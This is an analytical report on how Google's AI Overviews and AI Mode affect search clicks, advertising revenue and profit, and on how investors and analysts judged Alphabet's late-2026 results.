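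Ahrefs, which sells software for improving a website's ranking, studied 300,000 search phrases and estimated in April 2025 that an AI Overview reduced clicks to the top-ranked page by 34.5%. By February 2026, its estimate had risen to 58%. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported on a much smaller check of ten websites, in which the combined click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search.

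These companies profit when website owners worry about AI, so they have a reason to publicize large losses. Google has the opposite interest. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year. The experiment measured clicks per search, so it doesn't directly contradict that. Across all searches, including those that don't trigger an overview, people made 0.64 unpaid clicks per search when overviews were hidden and 0.52 when they were visible, a drop of 19%. About 23% more searches would offset that drop. Such growth could come from overviews or from something unrelated, and Google doesn't publish the growth figure.

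Google also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their revised paper by checking how quickly people left the websites they visited, whether they went back to the results, and how long they stayed. None of these differed between the groups, according to PPC Land.

Estimates of how often overviews appear vary widely. They appeared on 18% of searches in Pew's data from March 2025, more than 20% in SparkToro's from early 2026, and 42% in the experiment that winter, whose participants were all active desktop users. If an overview on every search would cost at most $30 billion a year, the maximum falls to about $6 billion if overviews appear on 20% of searches and about $12 billion if they appear on 42%.

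### Why queries with AI answers have fewer ad clicks anyway

Google shows overviews mainly for questions that a short text can answer, and people who ask such questions are rarely about to buy something. Comparing pages with and without overviews therefore mixes the effect of the overview with existing differences between the searches. The hidden-overview experiment can separate the two.

| Clicks per search | Overview shown | Overview triggered but hidden | No overview triggered |
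|---|---|---|---|
| On unpaid links | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| On ads | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For unpaid links, the simple comparison happens to give nearly the right answer. 0.38 is 40% lower than 0.63, and the measured effect of an overview was a 38% reduction. For ads, the same comparison is badly misleading. The drop from 0.05 to 0.02 suggests that overviews eliminate 60% of ad clicks, but these queries drew just as few ad clicks when the overview was hidden.

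Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates on informational queries with AI Overviews fell 68% for ads and 61% for unpaid links between June 2024 and September 2025. *Google AI Overviews drive 61% drop in organic CTR, 68% in paid* (2025) is based on 3,119 queries across 42 organizations, with 25.1 million appearances of unpaid links and 1.1 million of ads.

Both falls include the effects of everything else that changed in those 15 months. On queries without an overview, the rate for unpaid links also fell, by 41%. If the queries with overviews had followed the same trend, they would have kept 59% of their original rate, but they kept only 39%. That is 34% lower than the trend would predict, close to the 38% in the experiment. The 68% fall for ads needs a similar correction before anyone can attribute it to overviews.

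Paid clicks can also rise while the click-through rate falls. If Google shows an ad 1,000 times and 10% of people click, the advertiser gets 100 clicks. If Google then shows it 2,500 times, mostly to people who are less interested, and 5% click, the advertiser gets 125. Google did broaden the range of searches that its ads can match during this period, and company-wide paid clicks kept growing.

The mix of queries without overviews also changes. Seer Interactive notes that these queries now come more from people who were going to click anyway. The click-through rate for unpaid links on informational queries without an overview rose from 2.93% to 3.97% in 2025, across 901 million appearances. Such a rise can happen even if nobody changes their behavior. If half of 100 queries have a rate of 2% and half have a rate of 4%, the average is 3%. If Google then puts overviews on 40 of the low-rate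 queries, the average for the remaining 60 rises to 3.7%.

This rise seems to conflict with the 41% fall that Seer reported earlier for queries without overviews. The two figures come from different samples and periods, which shows how much agency averages depend on the clients and queries behind them. Seer has also become less pessimistic. It had predicted that click-through rates on queries with overviews would keep falling in 2026, but Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reported that they did not keep falling in January and February.

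### How many searches AI Mode takes

AI Mode was still a small part of search in early 2026. Tech Newsday reports that only 0.34% of searches in SparkToro's data moved into AI Mode between January and April. At 5 trillion searches a year, that is about 4 billion a quarter. AI Mode would have had to more than quadruple its share within a few months to take another 14 billion commercial searches, the number that could explain the whole third-quarter slowdown.

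That is possible, since Google has been making it easier to go from an overview into AI Mode. The 0.34% also appears to leave out questions that people type directly into AI Mode, so the true share was higher. But someone who moves to AI Mode from an ordinary search has already seen the ordinary results page and any ads at the top of it, so Google may have earned money from the search before the person left.

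Estimates of how often people in AI Mode click through to a website differ by a factor of ten. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) found that external clicks stayed below about 3% between May and August 2025. Sussman works for iPullRank, an agency that advises companies on search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 30% of AI Mode conversations led to a website. Their participants had to use AI Mode even to find a particular site, and a conversation with several questions offers several chances to click.

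People may click through to websites more often when they want to buy something. In a user test, AI Mode sent traffic to websites on 69% of transactional queries, such as choosing a doctor or dentist, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries*. The article argues that most earlier studies looked at informational queries, where an AI answer is most likely to replace the click. Google earns nothing when someone visits a dentist's website through an unpaid link. But the result means that people ready to spend money still leave AI Mode to do so, and Google can charge for some of those visits if it finds a place for the ads.

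## What economic models say about AI answers and search profit

An AI query can earn less than an ordinary search and still add to Google's profit. The outcome depends on what the answer costs and on how many ordinary searches it replaces. Let an AI query earn r in advertising and cost c to serve, and let an ordinary query earn R and cost C. Let s be the share of AI queries that replace an ordinary one. Google makes r − c on each AI query and gives up R − C on each ordinary query that disappears, so on average

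change in profit per AI query = (r − c) − s(R − C)

AI search therefore adds to profit only if

s < (r − c) ÷ (R − C)

### The formula with numbers

An ordinary search brings Google at most about 4 cents of revenue (R) and costs about 0.2 cents to serve (C), if Morgan Stanley's 2023 estimate still holds. Each ordinary search that disappears therefore costs Google at most about 3.8 cents of profit. Google has not published the revenue (r) or cost (c) of an AI Mode query. Suppose one earns one cent, as in the earlier examples, and costs 0.5 cents, about a quarter of the 1.98-cent ceiling. Its profit is then 0.5 cents, and the break-even share is at least 0.5 ÷ 3.8, or about 13%.

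The table starts with 1,000 ordinary searches and adds 100 AI queries, most of which are additional in the first case and replace ordinary searches in the second.

| | No AI queries | 10 of 100 displaced | 60 of 100 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 1,000 | 990 | 940 |
| AI queries | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue | $40.00 | $40.60 | $38.60 |
| Serving cost | $2.00 | $2.48 | $2.38 |
| Profit | $38.00 | $38.12 | $36.22 |
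| Revenue per query | 4.00¢ | 3.72¢ | 3.71¢ |

Revenue per query falls by about 7% in both cases, but profit (revenue minus serving cost) rises by 12 cents in one and falls by $1.78 in the other. If Google also pays partners a fifth of its revenue from both kinds of query, the break-even share drops from 13% to 10%.

These results depend heavily on the guesses for r and c. The next table leaves the ordinary search unchanged and shows the largest share of displaced queries at which AI Mode would still break even.

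| An AI query earns | Costs 0.2¢ | Costs 0.5¢ | Costs 1.0¢ | Costs 1.98¢ (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1¢ | 21% | 13% | 0% | Always a loss |
| 2¢ | 47% | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| 3¢ | 74% | 66% | 53% | 27% |
| 4¢ | 100% | 92% | 79% | 53% |

Schindler's claim that most AI Mode queries are incremental means only that s is below 50%. If so, a profit is guaranteed when an AI query earns at least 1.9 cents (half of the 3.8 cents) more than it costs. Below that margin, investors would need to know the actual value of s to tell whether there is a profit.

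Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that AI Mode is the one lasting cause of the slowdown, because Google keeps expanding it while currency swings and one-off events pass. Forrester, whose company measures how visible brands are in AI answers, expects the gap between queries and revenue to widen until ads in AI answers earn more. The gap probably will widen, but the middle column of the first table has the same gap and a higher profit, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that Google is losing money.

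The break-even share also depends on which kind of search disappears. If it is a commercial search worth 20 cents, the share falls from 13% to about 2.5%. If the search would have shown no ads, Google saves 0.2 cents. A shopper's question should also earn more than average in AI Mode, so Google would have to run the calculation separately for each kind of query. The share s can exceed 100%, since one detailed question may replace three short searches.

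AI Overviews need a different calculation because they appear on the ordinary results page. If revenue per search stays the same, as Schindler said in 2025, every overview lowers profit by its own cost, and Google has to make that up with extra searches. Google puts that increase at more than 10% and called the effect "even stronger" in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. If searches rise by 10% and each brings in 4 cents, Google's profit rises as long as an overview costs less than about 0.35 cents. Queries that trigger overviews draw fewer ad clicks than others, though, and if each brings in 2 cents, the limit is about 0.16 cents. Both limits lie between the 0.07 cents estimated for a median Gemini prompt and the 0.59-cent ceiling, so overviews could plausibly pay for themselves through extra use if Google's 10% figure is right.

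### Why an AI query may earn little

An advertiser's bid depends on how likely a click is to end in a sale. Suppose a shop makes $40 on each pair of running shoes. If one in 20 people who click on its ad buys a pair, a click is worth up to $2.00 to the shop. If the visitors are still deciding whether to take up running and only one in 100 buys, a click is worth up to 40 cents. Many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning they come from people who are still deciding whether to buy.

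A conversation also has fewer places for ads. Ads can be rare even on results pages with an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found a Google search ad on 164 of 7,583 such pages, or 2.2%, and only 39 had an ad above the overview. Ads must be rare there largely because overviews often answer questions that no advertiser wants. The paper treats the ads it found as evidence that Google keeps its search revenue when an overview appears, but a count of ads can't show whether people still click on them. Google could put more ads inside the answers, but it would then have to make clear to users which parts advertisers paid for, as Kahn pointed out in 2023.

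Long questions can reduce competition in the auction. In the earlier example, three advertisers bid on "running shoes for flat feet", and Google earned 39 cents from the page. Suppose a question about flat feet, body weight and marathon training matches only advertiser A's campaign. With nobody to outbid, A pays the minimum price. If the minimum is $1.00 and A's chance of a click is still 6%, Google earns 6 cents. Google can bring back some bidders by matching ads more loosely, as AI Max does, at the risk of showing ads that don't fit the question.

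The answer can also make the ad unnecessary. Someone who used to click on three shoe ads to compare models may now read the comparison in AI Mode and go straight to one shop. This tension predates AI answers. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work by Taylor for the point that a richer free service can reduce advertising revenue in the short term. The experiment that hid AI Overviews found no measurable effect on ad clicks, but the effect could be larger in AI Mode, where the answer replaces the whole results page.

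### Why it may earn more later

Longer questions in AI Mode can also help Google. If 2% of people who click on an ad for "running shoes" buy a pair, the shop can pay up to 80 cents per click. If the question includes the runner's weight, foot shape and race date, and Google can pick the right shoe, perhaps 4% will buy, and the shop can pay up to $1.60. This raises r only if the gain outweighs the loss from having fewer bidders. With only one bidder, the shop keeps most of the extra value, because competing bids set the price.

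Google is also still adding ad formats, including ads that appear later in a conversation. According to 赵, Schindler told analysts in October that advertising experiments had encouraging results and that Google was extending ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews to more queries. He gave no figures, and Abu-Fadel notes that the results don't show how quickly the new formats will narrow the gap with ordinary search.

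A larger change would come from purchases completed inside the conversation. In January 2026 Google announced a checkout that lets people buy from some American retailers without leaving AI Mode. If Google took a hypothetical 2% commission on a $120 pair of shoes, it would earn $2.40 per sale, and one sale in every 200 conversations would bring in 1.2 cents per conversation. If Google earned money this way, paid clicks could fall while revenue rose, and the figures analysts now use to judge search would become less informative.

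### Auctions for ads inside an answer

Google's ordinary auction sells ranked places on a page. Generated text has no fixed places, and its exact wording is unknown until the model writes it. Economists and computer scientists, many of them at Google, have proposed several ways to run an auction for such text.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) assumes that each advertiser has its own language model, which represents the text the advertiser wants. The auction combines the models' outputs one token at a time, and a higher bid pulls the wording further toward that advertiser. A hotel and an airline could share one ad for a trip. The main result is a version of the second-price rule, in which winners pay according to the competition they face, not their own bid. It works even though advertisers never state what each possible text is worth to them. The auction would be expensive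 to use in search because it would need output from several models for every token.

In the design by Dubey, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Auctions with LLM Summaries*, the auction stays separate from the writing. The auction gives each ad a share of "prominence", and a language model then writes a summary of the ads that follows those shares, for example by giving one product twice as many words as another. A third component predicts how many clicks each share will bring. Dubey and colleagues, who work at Google Research, show that advertisers do best by bidding what a click is really worth to them if three conditions hold:

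- A higher bid never lowers an ad's prominence.
- More prominence brings at least as many clicks on average.
- The click predictions are right on average.

The prices must also follow a particular rule, which charges for each additional chance of a click at the lowest bid that would have won it. Suppose a bid of at least $1 wins enough prominence for a 1% chance of a click, and a bid of at least $2 raises the chance to 3%. An advertiser who bids $3 pays $1 for the first percentage point and $2 for each of the other two:

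1% × $1 + 2% × $2 = 5 cents per showing, or about $1.67 per click

Bidding $4 would change neither the clicks nor the price, and bidding $1.50 would lose clicks that are worth more to the advertiser than they cost. In tests with artificial queries and ads, the design produced more total value than an ordinary ranked list. Total value includes what advertisers gain as well as what Google earns, so the result does not mean that Google would earn more.

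The design most like AI Mode comes from *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) by Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google. It places ads at various points in a longer text. The usual assumption for an ordinary auction is that the top place gets more clicks than the second by the same factor for every ad. But in a text about pet care, an ad for dog food belongs beside the sentence on nutrition and an ad for a vet beside the one on check-ups, so Balseiro and colleagues assume a separate click rate for every combination of ad and position. They also assume that the software can estimate all these rates accurately.

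Balseiro and colleagues use two models of how ads in the same answer compete for attention. In the first, the reader considers all the ads and clicks on at most one. If two ads would each have a 10% chance of a click when shown alone, each has about a 9.1% chance when they are shown together. In the second, the reader goes through the ads in order and stops at the first click, so the same two ads have chances of 10% and 9%. The best auction can be computed efficiently for the first model. For the second, they found only approximate solutions, with guarantees that weaken as the number of ad positions grows.

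Ads compete for attention, which limits how much Google can gain by adding more. An ad that pays $5.00 per click and has a 10% chance of being clicked earns 50 cents on average. In the model where readers consider both ads, adding a second that pays 40 cents per click lowers the total to 49 cents, because it takes clicks from the first.

These designs make it plausible that Google can sell ads inside generated text without fixed places on a page. They don't provide an estimate of r, because bids and click rates are inputs to the models. The models also take advertiser demand as given, so they don't capture how early questions and thin auctions lower r by weakening that demand.

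### The comparison with mobile phones

Pichai compared AI search with Google's move to mobile phones more than a decade ago, according to 赵. Pichai said Google focused then on making search work well for users, and the money followed. His claim can be tested against Google's results from those years. The table shows third quarters, with year-over-year growth.

| Third quarter of | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | Revenue from Google's own sites |
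|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +28% | +5% | +39% |
| 2012 | +33% | −15% | +15% |
| 2013 | +26% | −8% | +22% |
| 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

The older figures and the 2026 figures are defined differently, but their directions of change are still comparable. The older click figures include ads on partner websites, and the older revenue figures include YouTube, while the 2026 figures, from Rijo and Xinhua, cover "Search and other".

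The early years support Pichai in one respect: revenue growth recovered after dropping sharply in 2012, when people were moving to phones and advertisers paid less for clicks there. Annual revenue from Google's own sites rose from $26.1 billion in 2011 to $45.1 billion in 2014. But the price per click was still falling in 2013, and revenue grew because the number of clicks rose faster than the price fell. Exchange rates and growth in poorer countries, as well as phones, contributed to the lower prices.

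The 2026 slowdown has the opposite pattern, with rising prices and slower growth in clicks. If AI Mode were repeating the mobile transition, it should be bringing in many more paid clicks, even if they are cheap. It had little chance to do so by September, because Google was still restricting ads in AI Mode. Paid clicks in the quarters after the worldwide launch of those ads will be a better test. Faster growth in clicks would support the comparison even if the average price fell.

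Google may also be able to reuse its remedy for low mobile ad prices. In 2013 it moved advertisers to a system that combined computers and phones in one campaign, so businesses that had never planned for mobile began to bid on mobile ads. Google now similarly draws ads for AI Overviews from existing campaigns.

AI search is harder for Google than the shift to phones was, for two reasons. First, AI answers take more computing than ordinary searches. A search on a phone took about as much as one on a computer, so the main problem then was low revenue. In the table of break-even shares, a query that earns 2 cents and costs 0.2 cents can be displaced 47% of the time before Google loses money, but only 26% of the time if it costs 1 cent. Second, Google could lose more users to competitors. It owned Android and paid Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone, so people who switched to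 phones mostly kept using Google, but people who switch to a chatbot may choose ChatGPT.

### The defensive argument

Offering AI answers may be Google's best choice even if they lower its profit per search, because people who want them could otherwise go elsewhere. On this view, comparing AI Mode with the search business of 2022 is misleading, since that business would not have survived unchanged once ChatGPT existed.

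The formula can include this. Let k be the number of ordinary searches that each AI query keeps from going to a rival:

change in profit per AI query = (r − c) − (s − k)(R − C)

With the earlier figures, where an AI query earned one cent and cost half a cent, s − k has to be below 13%. If 60% of AI queries are displaced, every 100 AI queries would have to keep at least 47 ordinary searches at Google.

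The same condition is easier to judge for a single user. Suppose someone makes 100 ordinary searches a month, worth $3.80 in profit to Google. With AI Mode, they make 20 AI queries and 88 ordinary searches, worth $3.44, so Google earns 36 cents less. Google still earns more overall if more than about 9% of such users would have left altogether without AI Mode and none leave with it. That share is plausible for young people who like chatbots, but perhaps not for everyone else.

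Competition also limits how much Google can earn from each answer. Zhang and colleagues model a company that decides for each query whether to show ads. An ad brings in money immediately, while an ad-free answer makes the user more likely to return and eventually pay for a subscription. The best policy is to show an ad only if it earns more than it costs in future business. For example, if a user is worth $20 in future profit, an ad that earns 3 cents isn't worth showing if it raises the chance of losing that user by more than 0.15 percentage points.

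Stronger rivals raise this cutoff, so the company shows fewer ads. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads every time produced the most revenue early on but left fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up the loss. This result depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that users dislike ads. Their model also fits ChatGPT better than Google, which can earn money from the same person's ordinary searches without selling a subscription. That gives Google more reason to hold back on ads in AI Mode, as it did until October. Google faces less pressure to limit ads if its rivals show them too, as OpenAI has begun to do.

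The evidence that people would leave Google is mixed. Kahn described a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 650 Americans in May 2023, in which 60% of those aged 16 to 34 preferred asking ChatGPT to using Google Search. In the same period, Google's share of the search market rose slightly, to 93.1%. Both figures are poor measures of the threat, because people don't always do what they say in surveys, and the market share covers only search engines, so it would not fall if people took their questions to ChatGPT.

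Google's queries are growing rapidly, and Xinhua reports that its Gemini app has 1 billion users, which suggests that people are not abandoning Google in large numbers. AI search may have kept them, or they might have stayed without it. Total queries can also grow while rivals take the valuable ones. 赵 quotes a note in which Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether AI interfaces and agents were affecting more of the queries that earn money. When people search in the Gemini app instead, they stay with Google but don't see the results page or its ads.

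The browser experiments offer little support for the defensive argument, but they were too short to settle it. A convincing test would withhold AI answers from a random group of users for a year or more and track their use of both Google and rival chatbots. It would have to count commercial searches separately, because keeping a user who only looks up facts protects little revenue. Outsiders could approximate this test by comparing countries, since AI Mode reached them at different times in 2025. If the defensive argument is right, ChatGPT use should have grown more slowly after AI Mode arrived in a country than in similar countries that did not yet have it.

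## How investors, analysts and advertisers judged the results

On October 29, 2026, the day after Alphabet reported its results, its Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, the largest one-day percentage fall since its stock market debut in 2004. Lichtenberg's *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (2026) puts the loss in market value at about $482 billion. Some reports gave $511 billion, which was the loss at 9:35 that morning, when the price was slightly lower (EconoTimes, *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus*, 2026).

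Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained value on the day Alphabet's stock fell, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, rose 5.5%. A general loss of faith in AI spending would probably have hurt KLA too, although it had just reported strong profits.

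Alphabet's shares had already slipped from $344.18 on October 19 (Wallace, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Jumps 1.1%*) to about $325 just before the results. They were at $288.15 on November 9 (Griffin, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Climb 1.2%*). Early on November 20 they were at $272.17, about 6% lower than 24 hours earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17*).

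That second drop is much weaker evidence about search. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports that investors were selling AI companies in general on worries that the boom might be over. The S&P 500 lost 2.02% on November 19, according to *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), and fell sharply again the next day.

### Which piece of news mattered most

On October 28 investors learned that search revenue, earnings and cash flow had all missed forecasts and that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Nobody can say with certainty how much each of these contributed to a one-day fall in the share price. But a share price should react mainly to what investors did not expect, so it helps to compare the results with analysts' forecasts, which 赵 takes from Bloomberg.

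| | Reported | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other revenue | $63.35 billion | $64.85 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| All advertising revenue | $82.0 billion | $83.6 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion | $29.1 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Cloud operating profit | $11.1 billion | $9.8 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | $43.2 billion | −$2.6 billion |
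| Earnings per share | $2.12 | $2.99 | −$0.87 |
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $53.9 billion | −$11.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $55.8 billion | −$4.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$3.5 billion | −$5.6 billion |

One-off events can explain most of the misses in earnings and cash. Earnings fell 87 cents per share short of forecasts, and the paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings came to about 69 cents per share before tax. If analysts had left the $5.2 billion payment for the Android fine out of their forecasts, it would explain nearly all of the $5.6 billion shortfall in free cash flow. Alphabet also spent less on equipment in the quarter than analysts expected, but it kept its plan for the full year, so some of the spending may just come later.

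The miss in operating income is harder to explain. Cloud earned $1.3 billion more than expected, so the rest of the company must have fallen $3.9 billion short. The advertising shortfall would explain only $1.6 billion of that, even if every missing dollar had been pure profit. The newer European fines could explain another $1.0 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion suggests that costs outside Cloud were higher than analysts had assumed, though it doesn't show whether AI search was the reason.

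The search shortfall has no obvious one-off cause. Exchange rates and the previous year's revenue were public, so analysts could have allowed for both. This makes search the most likely main reason for the fall, but the shortfall was small. A shortfall of that size every quarter would total $6 billion a year. Investors were paying roughly 19 times earnings for Alphabet, so even if all $6 billion were untaxed profit, it would be worth $114 billion, less than a quarter of the value lost.

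Investors must therefore have changed their minds about later years, or about something other than search. If search revenue grows 12% a year instead of 15%, it ends up 12% lower after five years. Search is only about half of Alphabet's revenue, so even that shortfall would not justify the whole fall unless search supplied nearly all the profit.

The July results offer a partial comparison, because they showed free cash flow turning negative for the first time while search revenue grew 17%. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, valued Alphabet that month at about 22 times its expected 2027 earnings, which he called in line with historical averages. Lichtenberg reports that the figure was about 19 after the October results. IT-Times' *Alphabet festigt Führungsposition im Suchbereich* ("Alphabet strengthens its lead in search", 2026) reports that the research firm Evercore raised its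 price target after the July results.

Analysts were evidently willing to accept a cash shortfall while search was growing quickly. But in October Alphabet reported a second, larger shortfall, and borrowing had become expensive. Earlier that month, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had passed 5.30%, its highest level since 2002, according to the Associated Press. Investors may have worried more about the same spending because it cost more to finance.

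### What the analysts concluded

Post and co-author Nitin Bansal estimated that, excluding currency movements, search growth slowed by three percentage points from the previous quarter. A harder comparison with the year before accounts for two of those points, leaving about one for AI and everything else. One point of growth was worth a little under $600 million in the quarter. Because all these figures are rounded, the true remainder could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

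That remainder is smaller than the shortfall against forecasts, which was two to three points of growth. Analysts may have expected record query growth to make revenue grow faster, or underestimated the currency effect.

Post and Bansal also wrote that Google had indicated a small loss from traffic moving to AI Overviews, whereas Schindler named AI Mode in his public explanation. They thought the loss was "likely bigger" outside the United States, where Google has only begun to show many ads in the summaries. If so, part of the loss should shrink as those ads spread.

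Bank of America's most widely quoted figure was its valuation of Google's core search business at about 10 times earnings, compared with 18.7 for the S&P 500 and 13 for energy companies. A low multiple usually means that investors expect profits to grow slowly or shrink. But Google Search has no shares of its own, so an analyst has to value it by subtracting estimates for Cloud and the other businesses from the value of the whole company. Suppose a company is worth $100 and its search business earns $4. If its other businesses are worth $60, search is valued at 10 times earnings, but if they are worth $50, the multiple is 12.5. The low figure for search may partly reflect a high estimate for Cloud.

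Several commentators thought AI might be taking revenue from search. According to 赵, the investor Gene Munster wrote that search had beaten expectations since March 2025, and that if it missed them without any one-off factors, this could revive the fear that generative AI would slow its growth. Currency may have been one such factor.

Mark Shmulik of Bernstein called the slowdown a "material deceleration", according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). He also said that large investors had been hoping for Cloud growth of more than 115%, so the 103% growth disappointed some of them even though it beat published forecasts. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas described a different threat, from AI agents that browse and shop for people. If an agent compares products and places the order, no human sees the search ads, and Google would lose revenue even if AI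 Mode earned as much per query as ordinary search.

Thomas Monteiro of the financial site Investing.com went further, calling the quarter a moment of truth in which Alphabet had to find the right way to make money from AI or risk losing its lead in several core businesses. In November he told *The New York Times* that Google was giving up "the best business in the world" for one without the same advantages, according to Landymore. His argument is reasonable for search, where ads have worked extremely well and AI answers cost more to produce. It is less convincing for the company as a whole, since Cloud revenue had just doubled.

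Ethan Feller of Zacks Investment Research thought the AI boom had suffered a setback but wasn't over, and he cited Cloud's growth as proof of demand. He is right that customers want Google's computing, but they pay for it by renting servers and software, so their demand doesn't show that an AI answer can earn as much as a page of search results. He and Shmulik could both be right, since Shmulik was writing about search revenue rather than demand for AI.

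The academics interviewed for Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) also disagreed. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington thought Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise a competitor would do it. He said people who rely on AI Overviews don't click on ads, but the hidden-overview experiment found no measurable drop in ad clicks. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the share price drop an overreaction because Google had usually found ways to make money from new technology. Neither has an obvious financial interest in the answer, but they have no more access to Google's data than other outsiders.

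### How much the price targets add

Analysts at banks and brokers also publish price targets, the prices they expect a share to reach, usually within a year. The figures below come from Lichtenberg for Bank of America; Sanders's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Cantor Fitzgerald* (2026) and *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Gets Price Target Reduction from Wells Fargo & Company* (2026); and dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft Alphabet A-Aktie auf 'Buy'* (2026). "Overweight" is roughly a recommendation to buy.

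| Firm | Old target | New target | Cut | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $430 | $380 | 12% | Buy |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $420 | $350 | 17% | Overweight |
| Wells Fargo | $417 | $371 | 11% | Overweight |
| Jefferies | $445 | $400 | 10% | Buy |

The average cut to these analysts' price targets was about 12%, almost the same as the fall in the share price, so the average target was about 32% above the share price both before and after the results. The analysts mostly followed the share price down and kept their recommendations, so their new targets gave investors little information beyond the price itself.

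Bank of America's revision is more informative because Post gave a reason for it. He lowered the multiple he would pay for Alphabet's earnings from 27 to 24, citing slower growth in high-margin search. Dividing his old and new price targets by those multiples gives earnings of about $15.90 and $15.80 per share. He seems to have barely changed his profit forecast but become less confident about growth beyond the forecast period.

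Jefferies made the cut in early November and kept its $400 target in a later note that month, according to dpa-AFX. dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Alphabet A-Aktie auf 'Neutral'* (2026) reports that Bernstein, Shmulik's firm, kept a neutral rating and a $325 target. That target was about the same as the share price before the results and well above the price in early November, so even a firm with doubts about search did not expect the shares to keep falling.

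There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these price targets. JPMorgan raised its target from $420 to $425 about two weeks before the results (Sanders, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Price Target Raised to $425.00*). Analysts know the accounts well, but they don't see Google's revenue per query. Banks also earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, as Alphabet did on a large scale in 2026, so their analysts have a reason to stay on good terms with Alphabet's management.

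### What advertisers reported

Advertisers, unlike analysts, can see what they pay for a click and whether it leads to a sale. Marshall Evans, who manages Google ads for small businesses, told *The New York Times* in November that he was spending $500 a month on search ads for one client, down from $2,000 a month a year earlier. He had moved money to the streaming service Tubi and to Reddit, and complained that AI took up too much of the results page. Valerie Schlosser of the marketing agency VML called the change in how people search "arguably the biggest" in their behavior. Landymore, who recounts both interviews, concludes that fewer businesses are willing to pay for search ads.

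One client's budget is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Landymore cites no survey or agency spending data that would show whether the case is typical. Search revenue in the third quarter was $2.8 billion lower than it would have been with 17% growth, and more than 600,000 clients would each have had to cut $1,500 a month to account for that shortfall. Marketers also have some incentive to describe a dramatic change, because clients pay them for help with it.

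Alphabet's accounts are a better test, since they cover every advertiser. If many were leaving, the auctions should become less competitive and the price per click should fall. In the earlier example with three advertisers, A pays $4.00 per click to stay ahead of B. If B leaves, A only has to beat C, and its price drops to $2.50. But Alphabet's price per click rose 4% in the third quarter, and paid clicks rose too, so it's unlikely that many advertisers left before the end of September.

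Evans's client may still reflect a real problem for small businesses. If larger companies bid more for a limited number of clicks, a local shop can find search ads too expensive even as Google's revenue grows. The client's cut would then not necessarily be a bad sign for Google. Advertisers may also have begun to leave in larger numbers in October or November, which would show up first in the fourth-quarter figures for clicks and prices.

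Jarboe recommends that advertisers protect their existing search budgets while testing whether the new AI Mode ads pay. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), Google put AI Mode ads into ten more countries in the week of the results, giving advertisers more chances to run such tests. Rijo also found that a rumor that Google was retreating from AI Mode began with a single user whose AI Mode button had disappeared in one browser session. The search-news site that first reported the missing button could not reproduce the change, but other outlets soon repeated the rumor as fact.
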